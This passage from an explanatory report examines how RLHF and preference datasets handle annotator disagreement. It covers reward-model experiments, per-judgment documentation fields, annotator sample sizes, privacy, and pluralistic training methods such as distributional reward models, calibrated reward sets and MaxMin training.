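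When training limits how far the model can move from its starting point, RLHF's worst case grows exponentially with β. Suppose 97 percent of users value response Z at 1, X at 0.2 and Y at 0, while the other 3 percent value Y at 1 and the rest at 0. Almost all the comparisons involve Z, which nearly always wins. Y beats Z 3.6 percent of the time, because a few users strongly prefer Y, and X beats Z 3.2 percent of the time. The reward model therefore scores Y slightly above X. If the starting model almost never produces Z and the limit keeps it from learning to, training will favor Y, which is worth 0.03 to the average user, over X, which is worth 0.19. X would beat Y in 71 percent of direct comparisons, but the data contains too few of them to change the ranking.

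That example requires comparisons between responses that look very different from what the starting model writes. Developers often have the starting model write the responses that annotators compare, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be in that case. Distortion is a worst case over all possible populations, so it doesn't estimate the effect on a typical chatbot. In a simulation with more ordinary numbers, Shirali and colleagues trained a reward model on pooled votes from three made-up groups who liked responses of different lengths. Its rankings matched the groups' average preference on 89.6 percent of test comparisons.

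Average value is also a disputable goal, because it counts a value of 1 for one person the same as a value of 0.1 for each of ten others. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that serving whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

Some of the loss comes from giving every user the same mix of responses. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) describes two equally large groups, each of which values only its own favorite of two responses. Any single mix is worth 0.5 on average, but a model that knows each user's group can reach 1. The paper's method extends Nash learning's limit on distortion to every group the developer names in advance, including overlapping groups. The method was tested on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person. For the group that did worst, average distortion was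 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning without group information. This group therefore received about 93 percent of the value that the best single mix for its members could have provided, up from 78 percent. If group membership reveals nothing about people's preferences, the worst case is no better than it is without group information.

### Reward models trained on real disagreements

Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained two reward models on each of two real preference datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. One model was trained on majority labels and the other on every annotator's label, both starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a fairly small language model. The researchers tested each model on 500 comparisons it had not seen. The table shows the average probability each reward model gave to the response it favored, so 50 percent would mean no preference.

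| Annotators' judgments | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all votes | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed on a winner | 78.6% | 66.9% | 75.1% | 71.8% |
| Mostly called it a tie | 66.3% | 58.0% | 67.3% | 63.1% |
| Contested | 79.8% | 66.3% | 72.2% | 67.8% |
| Strongly contested | 82.0% | 69.0% | 73.1% | 69.4% |

"Agreed" means that no annotator preferred the response the majority rejected. "Contested" means that the comparison meets the same study's definition of diverging preferences. "Strongly contested" means that each response had at least one annotator who thought it significantly better.

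Training on all votes made the reward models less confident, as the six-to-four calculation predicts. Confidence fell by 8 to 14 points for MultiPref and about 4 points for HelpSteer2, but it fell on every kind of comparison, including those where annotators agreed. In MultiPref, both reward models favored one response about as strongly when annotators disagreed as when they agreed, and even more strongly when the disagreement was severe. In HelpSteer2, the preference was slightly weaker when annotators disagreed.

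The model trained on all votes fails more obviously when annotators agree than when they disagree. It predicts 67 percent when they agree, where it should be much more confident, and almost the same, 66 percent, on contested comparisons. The 66 percent isn't necessarily too high, because the winning side of a contested comparison in MultiPref can have up to three of the four annotators' votes.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues also tested whether a small score gap could warn of strong disagreement. They measured how often a strongly contested comparison had a smaller gap than another comparison in random pairings. A perfect warning would score 100 percent, and chance would score 50. With majority labels, the result was 46 percent in MultiPref and 48 percent in HelpSteer2. With all votes, it was 44 and 49 percent. Two much larger public reward models scored 49 and 40 percent on MultiPref.

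The six-to-four calculation assumes that a reward model can fit each comparison separately. On a new prompt, the model has to predict from the text alone whether people would disagree, and about 10,000 comparisons with a few votes each may not be enough to learn that. The researchers had more success with reward models that predict both an average and a spread of opinion, which suggests that the votes contain some usable information that a single score leaves out.

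They didn't train a language model on these scores, but the policy formula gives a rough idea of the effect. If a starting model gives both responses equally often in a contested MultiPref comparison with the average figures from the table, then with a penalty weight of 1, the trained model would give the favored response about 80 percent of the time using majority labels and about 66 percent using all votes. With a weight of 0.1, it would give the favored response at least 99.8 percent of the time in both cases, so keeping all the votes would make almost no difference to a user who wanted the other response.

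## What a preference dataset should record about disagreement

Recording individual votes lets developers compute a majority label at any time, and the votes can't be recovered from the label alone. Jha tried to compare annotator pools in four datasets but could not use two of them. HelpSteer2's original release contained average scores without annotator identities. In PRISM, each conversation had only one participant, so no two people judged the same responses.

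HelpSteer2 discarded annotators' identities, but PRISM did not, although Jha says both did. PRISM links every rating to a coded participant profile, as Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues explain in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), but it has no second person's rating of the same response. Nvidia could add individual ratings to HelpSteer2 later because it had kept them. Adding second ratings to PRISM would mean paying new people, whose views might differ from those of the participants from late 2023.

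In *The Role of AI-Based Software BrainScan*, Halil, Sitnikov and colleagues (2026) tested a commercial AI system on 1,419 head scans from patients with suspected strokes. Two radiologists read the scans separately and discussed their disagreements, but the dataset kept only the final diagnosis, not their individual readings. The researchers therefore couldn't calculate kappa, or even how often the radiologists had initially agreed.

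Halil and colleagues had to assume how reliable the diagnoses were. The AI detected 59.2 percent of the strokes caused by blocked vessels. The corrected figure would be 59.6 percent if the diagnoses wrongly counted 0.1 percent of the other scans as strokes, and 72.8 percent if they miscounted 3 percent. The radiologists' separate readings would have given some evidence about which error rate was more realistic, although two readers can also agree on a mistake. The researchers plan to keep separate readings in future.

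### What existing datasets keep

Several public datasets keep individual judgments. DICES (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023, *DICES Dataset*) contains safety ratings rather than preferences, but it has by far the most raters per item. Zhang, Milli and colleagues released Community Alignment alongside their survey of 15,000 people.

| Dataset | Size | People per item | Other details |
|---|---|---|---|
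| MultiPref | 10,461 comparisons | 4 (two crowdworkers, two experts) | Ties; slight or significant preference |
| PRISM | 8,011 conversations, 1,500 people | 1 | Ratings from 1 to 100; written feedback; background and personal values |
| DICES-350 | 350 conversations | 123, or 104 after quality checks | 16 safety questions with an "unsure" option; time taken; background |
| Community Alignment | 233,319 comparisons, 3,603 people | At least 10 on 2,582 prompts | Reasons for 44% of comparisons; background |

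MultiPref had several people judge the same prompts before Community Alignment did, though only four per comparison. Zhang, Milli and colleagues nevertheless call Community Alignment the first preference dataset of this kind. Even in Community Alignment, annotators judged the same prompts only in the first turn, because they wrote their own after that.

PRISM has the most detailed profiles. Researchers were still using it in 2026 to experiment with personalized models, and *PRISM-X* (2026) explains that few datasets have the features these experiments need. A newer release, *Rushes* (Xu, Leandro and colleagues, 2026), keeps a different kind of individual history, with 44,226 choices by 8,167 people playing through AI-generated stories. These choices show what engages players, which may differ from what they would call a good response.

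DICES shows how much can depend on whose label a developer keeps. The safety experts' label differed from the crowd's majority label on 34 percent of conversations. The experts said "unsafe" and the crowd said "safe" on 30 percent, and the reverse was true on 4 percent. A dataset that recorded only one of these labels would have hidden the disagreement.

Keeping every vote doesn't help if annotators never saw the response they wanted. Zhang, Milli and colleagues repeatedly drew four responses from the same model and had an AI judge classify them. On average, only 15 percent of these sets included a response that leaned toward traditional values. When the researchers instead asked for four responses that "represent diverse values", the figure rose to 60 percent. If religious annotators see four secular replies to the grief prompt, they will pick one of them, and the dataset will show no disagreement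 about religion. The dataset should therefore also record how the developer generated the responses.

### A record for each judgment

Published guidance mostly covers datasets as a whole. *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022), a set of questions for people who document datasets, includes one about how individual responses relate to the final labels. *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (2024) includes a field for annotators' demographics and uses DICES as an example.

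*Capturing Expert Arguments from Medical Adjudication Discussions in a Machine-readable Format* (Schaekermann, Beaton and colleagues, 2019) describes a more detailed format for individual cases in sleep research. The format records, in each round of discussion, every expert's label, reasons and confidence in the evidence. If two experts disagree about whether a patient was awake, for example, the record can show that only one thought the patient had blinked.

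The table adapts these ideas to preferences. "New" marks a suggestion that goes beyond the named sources.

| Field | Question it answers | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator code | Do the same people keep losing? | PRISM, DICES, Community Alignment |
| Annotator pool | Would other kinds of annotators choose differently? | MultiPref |
| Instructions version | What did the developer ask? | *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* for datasets; new for each judgment |
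| Preference, including ties, and its strength | Which response is better, and by how much? | MultiPref |
| Whether each response is acceptable | Could the annotator live with the other one? | Chua and colleagues |
| Reason | Why did the annotator choose it? | Community Alignment |
| Confidence | How sure is the annotator of the relevant facts? | Schaekermann and colleagues, adapted |
| Repeated items | Does the annotator choose the same way again? | Ghafouri and colleagues |
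| Preference after discussion | Did anyone switch? | Schaekermann and colleagues |
| Cause of a switch | Did the annotator correct a mistake? | New |
| How the dispute ended | Where did the final label come from? | *CrowdWorkSheets* for datasets; new for each comparison |

Annotators need a separate option for ties because a tie means something different from an even split. If two annotators strongly prefer A and two strongly prefer B, their ratings average out to a tie, but they disagree sharply, whereas four annotators who all mark a tie agree. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, Santosh and Plank, 2025) draws this distinction. A tie doesn't show whether both responses are good or both are bad, so annotators should also mark whether each one is acceptable.

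Written reasons are useful, but the instructions influence what annotators write. Wang and colleagues told annotators to focus on substance and found that only 5.9 percent of the reasons in HelpSteer2-Preference discussed style, which they took as a sign that the guidance had worked. Yet Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that length was the most common cause of disputes in HelpSteer2, which has the same prompts and responses. The findings aren't directly comparable, because the first covers all comparisons and the second only disputed ones. Still, annotators may avoid mentioning a factor that the instructions discourage, even if it influenced them.

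A length limit can have a similar effect. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) limited annotators' reasons to one or two sentences, and they averaged 215 characters, compared with 483 in the earlier dataset. The shorter reasons mentioned qualities such as correctness less often. A reader who hadn't seen the instructions might conclude that annotators had stopped caring about correctness.

Reasons are easier to count when annotators choose them from a list, but annotators may stop after choosing one. In a pilot of the sleep-staging system, more than 2,000 explanations cited a single rule and fewer than 3 percent cited two. A text box beside the list would let annotators add reasons the list leaves out.

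A preference dataset should record a consistency score for each annotator, based on repeated items, instead of a pass or fail. In PluriHarms, Ghafouri and colleagues found that inconsistency varied gradually from person to person, with no separate cluster of bad annotators.

The record can also link each annotator code to answers about the person's background, if the developer chooses the questions carefully. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate-speech datasets, found that more than half reported no annotator demographics. Thirty-three reported age, but only seven reported relevant experience, such as experience of online abuse, and only three reported political leanings. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* recommends asking about whatever is likely to cause disagreement in the task at hand. For the grief prompt, annotators' religion would probably be more informative than their age.

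### A contested refusal, filled in

Ruth and Carl disagreed about whether a chatbot should suggest ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government. Suppose Mei and Omar judge the same two responses. All four are invented, and a real record would use codes instead of names. They all work from version 3 of the instructions, which tells them to choose the response the assistant should give.

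| Field | Ruth | Carl | Mei | Omar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pool | Crowdworker | Crowdworker | Expert | Expert |
| First preference | Refusal, much better | Answer, much better | Refusal, slightly better | Tie |
| Acceptable responses | Refusal | Answer | Refusal | Both |
| Reason | An attack on an elected government shouldn't be entertainment | Fiction has always done this | The user is planning a real revolt | Either reply suits a casual question |
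| Confidence | High | High | Low | High |
| Same choice when repeated | Yes | Yes | Not repeated | Yes |
| After discussion | No change | No change | Answer, slightly better | No change |
| Cause of switch | None | None | Had overlooked "video game" | None |

The last field would contain "unresolved", with two votes for the answer, one for the refusal and one for a tie. Before the discussion, the refusal had led by one vote. If the developer kept only the final majority label, nobody could tell that correcting one misreading had reversed the result or that Ruth still objected.

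Mei and Ruth first voted for the same response, but the developer should treat their votes differently. Mei withdrew hers because she had misread the prompt, so the developer can leave it out of training and keep it in the record as a corrected error. Ruth did not misread the prompt, so her vote remains a dissent if the developer decides that the model should answer.

To keep these categories separate, only the annotator who cast a vote should be able to withdraw it. Otherwise, a developer could remove inconvenient dissents by calling them mistakes. If Ruth refused to withdraw a vote that relied on a false claim, the developer could still give it no weight and record why.

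### How many people to ask

Suppose 30 percent of a population prefers response B. If a developer picks n people at random, the chance that none of them prefers B is 0.7ⁿ. With three people, this is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34.3 percent. A majority of the three prefers B when exactly two or all three do:

3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 0.216

A sample of three annotators will therefore include no one from the minority about a third of the time, and will make B look like the majority preference about a fifth of the time. The last column of the table gives the standard error, which is the typical size of the error in the estimated share.

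| Annotators | Nobody prefers B | Majority prefers B | Typical error in B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 34.3% | 21.6% | 26 points |
| 5 | 16.8% | 16.3% | 20 points |
| 10 | 2.8% | 4.7% | 14 points |
| 25 | 0.01% | 1.7% | 9 points |

(Ten annotators also split evenly 10.3 percent of the time.)

If 30 percent of people prefer B, ten annotators will usually include at least one of them, but estimating that share to within 10 points, with 95 percent confidence, would take about 81. Smaller minorities require more annotators to detect. To have a 95 percent chance of including at least one person who prefers B, a developer needs 9 annotators if the true share is 30 percent, 29 if it is 10 percent and 59 if it is 5 percent.

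These figures assume a random sample and accurate votes. Ten annotators from a secular crowdworking pool could easily miss a religious minority that makes up 30 percent of the public. Careless votes can also look like a minority preference. If everyone prefers A but each annotator picks the wrong response 5 percent of the time, at least one of ten will vote for B 40 percent of the time. Annotators' reasons and repeated items help distinguish these errors from real disagreement.

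### Dissents in courts and datasets

Xu, Santosh and Plank describe how language researchers first treated disagreement as noise to remove, and later as a signal that could improve a model. They argue that developers should now preserve it for its own sake because it reflects the diversity of human values. By this argument, a developer would have reason to keep Ruth's vote even if it never made a model more accurate.

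They draw a comparison with courts, where published dissents help people hold judges to account and can influence later cases. A developer could similarly publish Ruth's objection while training a model to answer the video game question. Another developer who wanted a more cautious model could then reconsider the decision without starting again.

The analogy with judicial dissent is less convincing when an annotator's vote comes without a reason. A dissenting judge hears the same arguments as the majority and writes an opinion that others can examine, while an annotator may spend two minutes on a comparison and click a button. Judges are also publicly known, whereas Xu, Santosh and Plank cite a 2025 analysis which found that developers of major models had virtually stopped reporting annotators' backgrounds after 2022. A reader can learn little from a dissent without knowing who was on the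 panel or what they were asked to decide.

It is also debatable whether all disagreement has value in itself. That claim is easier to accept for Ruth and Carl's dispute than for a disagreement over how long an answer about necklaces should be. Xu, Santosh and Plank don't want to preserve errors, but they acknowledge that errors remain difficult to separate from real differences. A developer can leave the question open and still keep the votes people have already cast, because storing them costs very little and someone may need them later, but paying for more votes needs a stronger justification.

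### Costs and privacy

Zhang, Milli and colleagues paid their annotators $28 to $90 an hour, depending on education and country. In DICES, annotators took a median of two minutes per conversation. At that pay and speed, ten judgments on each of 10,000 comparisons would cost between $93,000 and $300,000 in wages, not counting time for discussion.

A cheaper plan is to have three annotators judge every comparison and seven more judge a random 1,000 of them. This would cost between $35,000 and $111,000. The extra annotators should also judge comparisons on which the first three agreed, because three people often agree even when a substantial minority would choose differently.

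Collecting more judgments from each person may bring less benefit than expected. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) examined models that predict individual annotators' opinions. The models worked better for annotators who agreed with others, but not significantly better for those who had provided more training data. This evidence is correlational, so it doesn't rule out a benefit from more data. If the result holds, a developer could ask more people for fewer judgments each, which would also reveal less about each person. However, this would make it harder to notice when the same person is repeatedly overruled.

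Replacing names with codes gives annotators only limited protection. PRISM's participants reported details such as age, ethnicity, religion and country of birth, and described their values in their own words. Kirk and colleagues checked the data for identifying information and banned attempts to identify anyone, but acknowledge that privacy risks remain. DICES-350 uses broader categories, but its two genders, three age groups and five racial groups make 30 combinations for 104 people, an average of three or four people each. Someone who knew that a colleague had taken part might therefore be able to find their answers.

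The votes themselves can be sensitive. An annotator who always prefers religious replies about grief has probably revealed something about their religion, even if the developer never asked. Written reasons can also identify annotators, for example by mentioning an unusual job.

Prabhakaran and colleagues distinguish four levels of detail in published datasets: one final label, the vote shares, each annotator's labels, and those labels together with the annotator's background. They call background information "tricky to share responsibly". A developer could publish each annotator's labels and share the background information only with researchers who agree to protect it. Annotators should know what will be released, and to whom, before they start, because nobody can recall every copy of a public dataset.

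Background information is still worth collecting because averages can hide harm to a minority. Kirk and colleagues simulated letting samples of 100 people in the US choose one model for everyone. The models chosen by all-white samples tended to be more popular with the population as a whole than those chosen by representative samples, but non-white participants were worse off with them.

A developer could misuse the same information by treating members of a group as interchangeable. In DICES, Latine raters agreed with one another most by one measure and White raters did by two others, so which group is most united depends on the measure. Knowing annotators' religion would let a developer check whether religious people are repeatedly outvoted on questions about grief, but it wouldn't justify filling in a religious annotator's missing vote as a vote for the religious reply.

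## Ways to train a model when annotators remain divided

A developer who has kept individual votes can train on them in at least five ways.

| Method | Input | Objective | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft labels | Vote shares | Predict the share of annotators who prefer each response | One score per response |
| Distributional reward model | Individual ratings | Predict how widely opinions spread | An average and a spread per response |
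| Calibrated set of reward models | Vote shares | Match the share of models on each side to the share of annotators | Several reward models, with a language model for each |
| Worst-off-group training | Votes sorted by group | Raise the score of the least satisfied group | One language model |
| Conditioned model | Votes linked to people or groups | Predict what each person or group prefers | Scores that depend on the user |

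Soft labels are the easiest option to adopt because they need no new kind of model, but their precision depends on the number of votes. With three annotators, a label can only be 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1, so the reward model has to learn a true preference share of 0.6 from many similar prompts. Even if it succeeds, the gap between the two replies' scores will be small, and a language model trained hard to maximize that score will still give the majority's reply almost every time.

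### Predicting a spread of opinion

Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained reward models to predict disagreement. Their main version treats opinions of a response as a bell curve with an average and a spread, so the difference between two responses is also a bell curve. A difference of less than 0.5 in either direction counts as a tie, 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant one. Training brings the predicted share of each rating close to its actual share among annotators.

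Suppose the average difference is 0.5 in favor of response A. The model predicts that half of annotators prefer A, whatever the standard deviation. But it predicts that 2 percent prefer B if the standard deviation is 0.5 and 31 percent if it is 2, a difference that a single score can't represent.

A second version, for HelpSteer2 only, predicts how many annotators would give a response each score from 1 to 5. It treats a response as divisive if both a 1 and a 5 are likely.

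The table shows how often each model predicted individual annotators' choices and how well it distinguished strongly contested comparisons from agreed ones. The second measure is AUROC, the random-pairing test that single scores failed, on which random guessing would score 0.5.

| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One score, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
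| One score, all votes | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Average and spread | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Shares of scores 1 to 5 | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

The best distributional model gained about 0.16 in AUROC on each dataset, with little or no loss of accuracy. The gain on MultiPref looks less impressive because one large public reward model scored 0.400 there, and an AUROC below 0.5 means the warning works better in reverse. A developer who took that model's large score gaps, instead of its small ones, as the sign of a dispute would have reached 0.600, nearly as good as the new method. The same reversal would barely beat chance on HelpSteer2, where the distributional models have a clearer advantage.

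An AUROC of 0.65 is too low to decide automatically which prompts are contested, but it could help a developer choose where to collect more votes. The researchers ranked the prompts in WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests, by predicted divisiveness and read the top 50. They found 21 disputes over whether to comply or refuse, and 8 unclear requests.

The predicted spread doesn't show who disagrees or why. If the developer trains a language model only to raise the average score, the spread has no effect on the model's replies.

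### Matching models to votes

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* uses a set of reward models that disagree with one another. Each model j has a weight αⱼ, and the weights add up to 1. For a given prompt, write p for the share of annotators who prefer response A to response B. The set's predicted share is the total weight of the models that score A higher:

p̂ = Σ αⱼ × [1 if rⱼ(A) > rⱼ(B), otherwise 0]

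The set is ε-pairwise calibrated if

average of (p̂ − p)² over prompts and pairs of responses ≤ ε

For a 60:40 split, p is 0.6, and the possible errors include:

| Set of reward models | p̂ | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| One model that favors A | 1 | 0.16 |
| One model that favors B | 0 | 0.36 |
| Two models with equal weights, one on each side | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| A model for A with weight 0.6, a model for B with weight 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |

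The weights stay the same for every prompt, which makes the task harder. If annotators split 80:20 on the next comparison, two models with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 can't produce 0.8, and the smallest possible squared error is 0.04. Three models with weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 could match both the 60:40 and 80:20 splits.

The criterion ignores the size of each score gap. A soft-label reward model with a gap of 0.41 predicts a 60 percent preference for A, but the criterion counts this as a full vote for A. This is reasonable because a language model trained on that score may give A nearly every time.

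The number of models needed depends on the error, ε, that a developer will accept, not on the number of annotators. If the developer could copy k randomly chosen annotators and weight them equally, the expected squared error on a 60:40 split would be 0.24/k, so 24 copies would reduce it to 0.01. The paper proves that a number of models proportional to 1/ε is always enough, and that no efficient algorithm can find a perfectly calibrated set in general unless P = NP. In practice, the researchers train one reward model on the vote shares, train the next on the remaining errors, and adjust the weights after each addition.

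The researchers tested this on four datasets with up to eight models each. Sets of two to four models usually had a lower error on new prompts than any single model that always picks a side could achieve, and adding more than about six brought little further improvement. In one dataset, other AI models supplied the scores in place of human annotators. The reward models also ranked new responses quite differently. The researchers used these rankings to approximate what a trained language model would say, so the test doesn't show how well the finished chatbots would represent people.

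The models in a calibrated set don't necessarily represent anyone's actual viewpoint. Many different populations can produce the same vote shares, so the model that favors religious replies about grief might rank replies on other topics in ways that no religious annotator would. A set that matches people's votes on pairs also might not match their first choices among three or more responses.

Some models in the set might represent extreme views. The paper proves that a developer can remove these outliers with a limited loss of calibration, but the guarantee is weak for divisive data. In MultiPref, an average of 63 percent of annotators take the majority side, so even the best single model would disagree with a random annotator 37 percent of the time. To count as an outlier, a model must disagree more than twice as often as that, plus an allowance for calibration error. When the calibration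 error ε is 0.01, the threshold is 2 × 0.37 + 3 × 0.1, or 104 percent, which no model can exceed.

### Training for groups and individuals

MaxMin-RLHF, a 2024 method by Chakraborty and colleagues, sorts preferences into groups and trains the language model to maximize

the lowest average score that any group gives its responses

Suppose 60 percent of users value a secular reply at 1 and a religious one at 0, and the other 40 percent have the opposite values. Training for the highest overall average gives everyone the secular reply, for an average of 0.6. MaxMin training gives each reply half the time, so both groups get 0.5. If the model could also write a bland reply worth 0.55 to everyone, MaxMin training would make it always give that reply.

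Group size makes no difference to this objective. If only 1 percent of users preferred religious replies, the model would still write the bland reply, and the average would fall from 0.99 to 0.55. The developer therefore has to decide which groups deserve this protection. The method also needs scores that mean the same thing in every group, which can't be derived from votes alone.

Coyne describes a related method by Ramesh and colleagues, also from 2024, that gives priority to the groups whose preferences the model fits worst. This could help a group with unusual views, but it could also keep increasing the weight of a group whose annotators answered carelessly, since no model can fit random answers well.

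A conditioned model receives information about the user along with the prompt. It uses the Bradley-Terry formula with a separate score r(A, u) for each user u. If A is the secular reply, the gap r(A, u) − r(B, u) could be 2 for a secular user and −2 for a religious one, which gives the secular user an 88 percent chance of preferring A and the religious user a 12 percent chance. The developer loses this information if they average over users again at the end, as happened in the HateXplain experiment.

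A conditioned model needs several judgments from the same person or reliable information about that person. Group membership is often a poor substitute, because people in the same group disagree. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) reviews research that uses a psychological theory of basic human values to describe a model's behavior by the values it expresses. A developer could let users choose such values instead of guessing them from age or religion. But a model that always agrees with its user's values may create an echo chamber. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* gives this risk as one reason to use a small set of shared models.

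### An experiment with four training choices

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues tested how such choices change a trained model, using the ratings from their survey about gender prompts. Each response had three raters on average, and their ratings differed 85 percent of the time.

The researchers trained seven fairly small language models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters and no safety filters. Most runs used direct preference optimization (DPO), which skips the reward model and trains the language model to make preferred responses more likely and rejected ones less likely. GPT-4o-mini, an older AI model, then scored the toxicity of the trained models' responses from 0 to 1.

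The table shows the average change in toxicity for five ways of handling disagreement. The number of labels for full consensus is an estimate based on the 85 percent disagreement rate.

| Training labels | Labels available | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Every rating | 5,475 | −0.242 |
| Average rating, rounded | 1,761 | −0.229 |
| Most common rating | 1,761 | −0.158 |
| One person's rating | 1,761 | −0.146 |
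| Unanimous ratings only | About 260 | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues found that keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53 percent more than majority vote did. They conclude that disagreement contains a useful signal and that preserving it improves safety. The advantage over unanimous labels could come just from having about twenty times as many labels. But label count doesn't explain why averaging, which had as many labels as majority vote, did almost as well as keeping every rating.

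The success of averaging also complicates the researchers' conclusion, because an average hides disagreement too. Majority vote may instead have done badly because three people choosing from five ratings often choose three different ones, in which case the researchers picked one at random. This would explain why majority vote did little better than using one person's rating.

The other comparisons had smaller effects, except for the choice of training method:

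- **Annotators' backgrounds.** Training on women's ratings instead of men's lowered toxicity by a further 0.035. Scores for emotional awareness, also from 0 to 1, were 0.049 higher with liberals' ratings than with conservatives', and 0.046 higher with White participants' ratings than with Black participants'.
- **Rating scale.** Five-point ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242, three-point ratings by 0.225 and yes-or-no ratings by 0.198. The researchers converted the original five-point ratings, so they didn't test how people would have answered on a shorter scale.
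- **Training method.** Ali and colleagues trained for low toxicity and emotional awareness together, using DPO and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that rewards responses for scoring above others to the same prompt. DPO lowered toxicity by 0.159 and raised emotional awareness by 0.084. GRPO managed 0.020 and 0.029.

DPO lowered toxicity by 0.243 when that was its only goal, but by less when the researchers also trained for emotional awareness. Emotional awareness improved by about the same amount whichever goal they chose.

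The main limitation of this experiment is that GPT-4o-mini decided which responses were toxic or emotionally aware. Two experts checked 50 responses and agreed with it 85 percent of the time, but the participants never rated the trained models. Black and conservative participants had seen more emotional awareness in the original responses than White and liberal participants had, so the groups may have had different standards. A model trained on Black participants' ratings could score lower with GPT-4o-mini and still suit Black users better. The experiment therefore measures how training choices affect GPT-4o-mini's judgments of two qualities, but not whose values the trained models reflect.

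The extended version of *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) also tested the models on 1,000 general-knowledge questions. Unanimous labels lowered the 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 5.5 points but raised the smallest model's by 1.3, so the effect was inconsistent.

### Weighting by strength of consensus

Pan, Yu and colleagues, in *FGD-Align*, give clear agreement more influence than weak agreement. They convert each annotator's mark into a number: 0.9 if A is clearly better, 0.7 if it is slightly better, 0.5 for a tie, and 0.3 or 0.1 if B is better. Each number also has a range of 0.1 on either side, to represent uncertainty. The method combines the marks into one consensus strength, μ, and trains with DPO on

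loss = −μ log σ(d) − (1 − μ) log σ(−d)

Here, d measures how much training has raised the probability of A relative to B. This is the soft-label loss with μ in place of the vote share, so its effect depends on how the method calculates μ.

The original five marks on the grief prompt become 0.7, 0.7, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1. The method first estimates a consensus while ignoring marks that are too far from the others. The published formula gives both votes for B zero weight at this stage. The method then ranks annotators by their closeness to the consensus and averages their marks, with the most weight in the middle of the ranking. If the weighting formula is read in the usual way, the two votes for B now have about 27 percent of the weight instead of 40, and μ is about 0.63, compared with 0.50 for a plain average. The researchers want to preserve minority preferences, but on this prompt their method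 moves the label towards the majority.

After training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a fairly small model, was tested on 200 MultiPref comparisons where annotators agreed and 200 where they disagreed. For the disputed comparisons, the "deviation score" is 1 minus the average distance between the model's predicted probability and 50 percent, so a model that always predicts 50 percent scores 1.

| Model | Accuracy when annotators agreed | Deviation score on disputes | AUROC |
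|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 72.5% | 0.920 | 0.726 |
| DPO on majority labels | 79.5% | 0.900 | 0.751 |
| SimPO, a DPO variant, on majority labels | 89.5% | 0.597 | 0.746 |
| FGD-Align | 90.0% | 0.921 | 0.812 |

FGD-Align matched SimPO's accuracy without SimPO's overconfidence on disputed comparisons. But its deviation score on those comparisons is almost the same as the untrained model's, so it avoided the damage that other methods did there without improving much on the untrained model. The score also treats 50 percent as the right answer to every dispute, although 75 percent would better describe a three-to-one vote.

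Pan and colleagues did not compare their method with ordinary soft labels based on vote shares, so it is unclear whether the extra steps help. The uncertainty ranges should have no effect, because they are all symmetrical and equally wide and so cancel out when the method calculates μ. Yet removing them reportedly lowered accuracy from 90.0 to 85.5 percent. This may mean that results vary by several points between training runs for unrelated reasons.

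After training, the model also gave more varied replies to disputed prompts than it had before, while the model trained with SimPO came to give almost identical replies. The researchers measured variety in wording, so the more varied replies may still express the same opinion.

### What the model should do when people disagree

How a chatbot ought to behave depends on what annotators disagree about, and none of these objectives settles it. Two prompts from MultiPref illustrate why. In one, a user has overheard the term "Schrödinger's cat" and wants an explanation. Both responses are reasonable, but one is more technical. In the other, a user asks for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One response objects, and the other begins to list methods.

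| What the model does | Explaining Schrödinger's cat | Disciplining a pet |
|---|---|---|
| Asks the user | Finds the right level, but delays a simple answer | May uncover the real problem, such as chewing |
| Presents several views | Can start simply and add detail | Gives the user the methods along with the objection |
| Adapts to the user | Works well, and mistakes are easy to correct | Gives the methods to the people most likely to use them |
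| Matches population shares | Gives many people the wrong level at random | Lets the user keep asking until the methods appear |
| Applies one public rule | Ignores harmless differences in taste | Protects all pets in the same way |

The explanation mainly affects the person who asked for it, so adapting to that person is the obvious choice, with a simple explanation as the default for someone who has only overheard the term. With the other prompt, the pet bears most of the risk and can't take part in the conversation.

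Matching population shares is especially weak protection. Suppose 70 percent of annotators want the model to object, so it objects 70 percent of the time. A user who asks five times has an 83 percent chance of getting the list at least once (1 − 0.7⁵). *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* recommends this randomness for stories and images, where users benefit from variety, but says that a neutral answer or refusal is often safer on highly contested issues.

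Asking a clarifying question is often sensible when a request is unclear, but AI judges can score it lower than answering. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that a judge gave answers covering several interpretations an average of 8.48 out of 10 and clarifying questions 6.94. On the divisive WildBench prompts, the judge always preferred complying to refusing, and clarifying questions lost in five of six cases. A developer who uses such a judge to train or select models may end up with a model that rarely asks questions or refuses, without having chosen that policy.

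### The case for one public rule

A single rule is predictable. Pet owners and animal charities can read it, and outside testers can check whether the model follows it. Users can't get a different answer just by describing themselves differently. A public rule can also protect people and animals who have no influence over a conversation.

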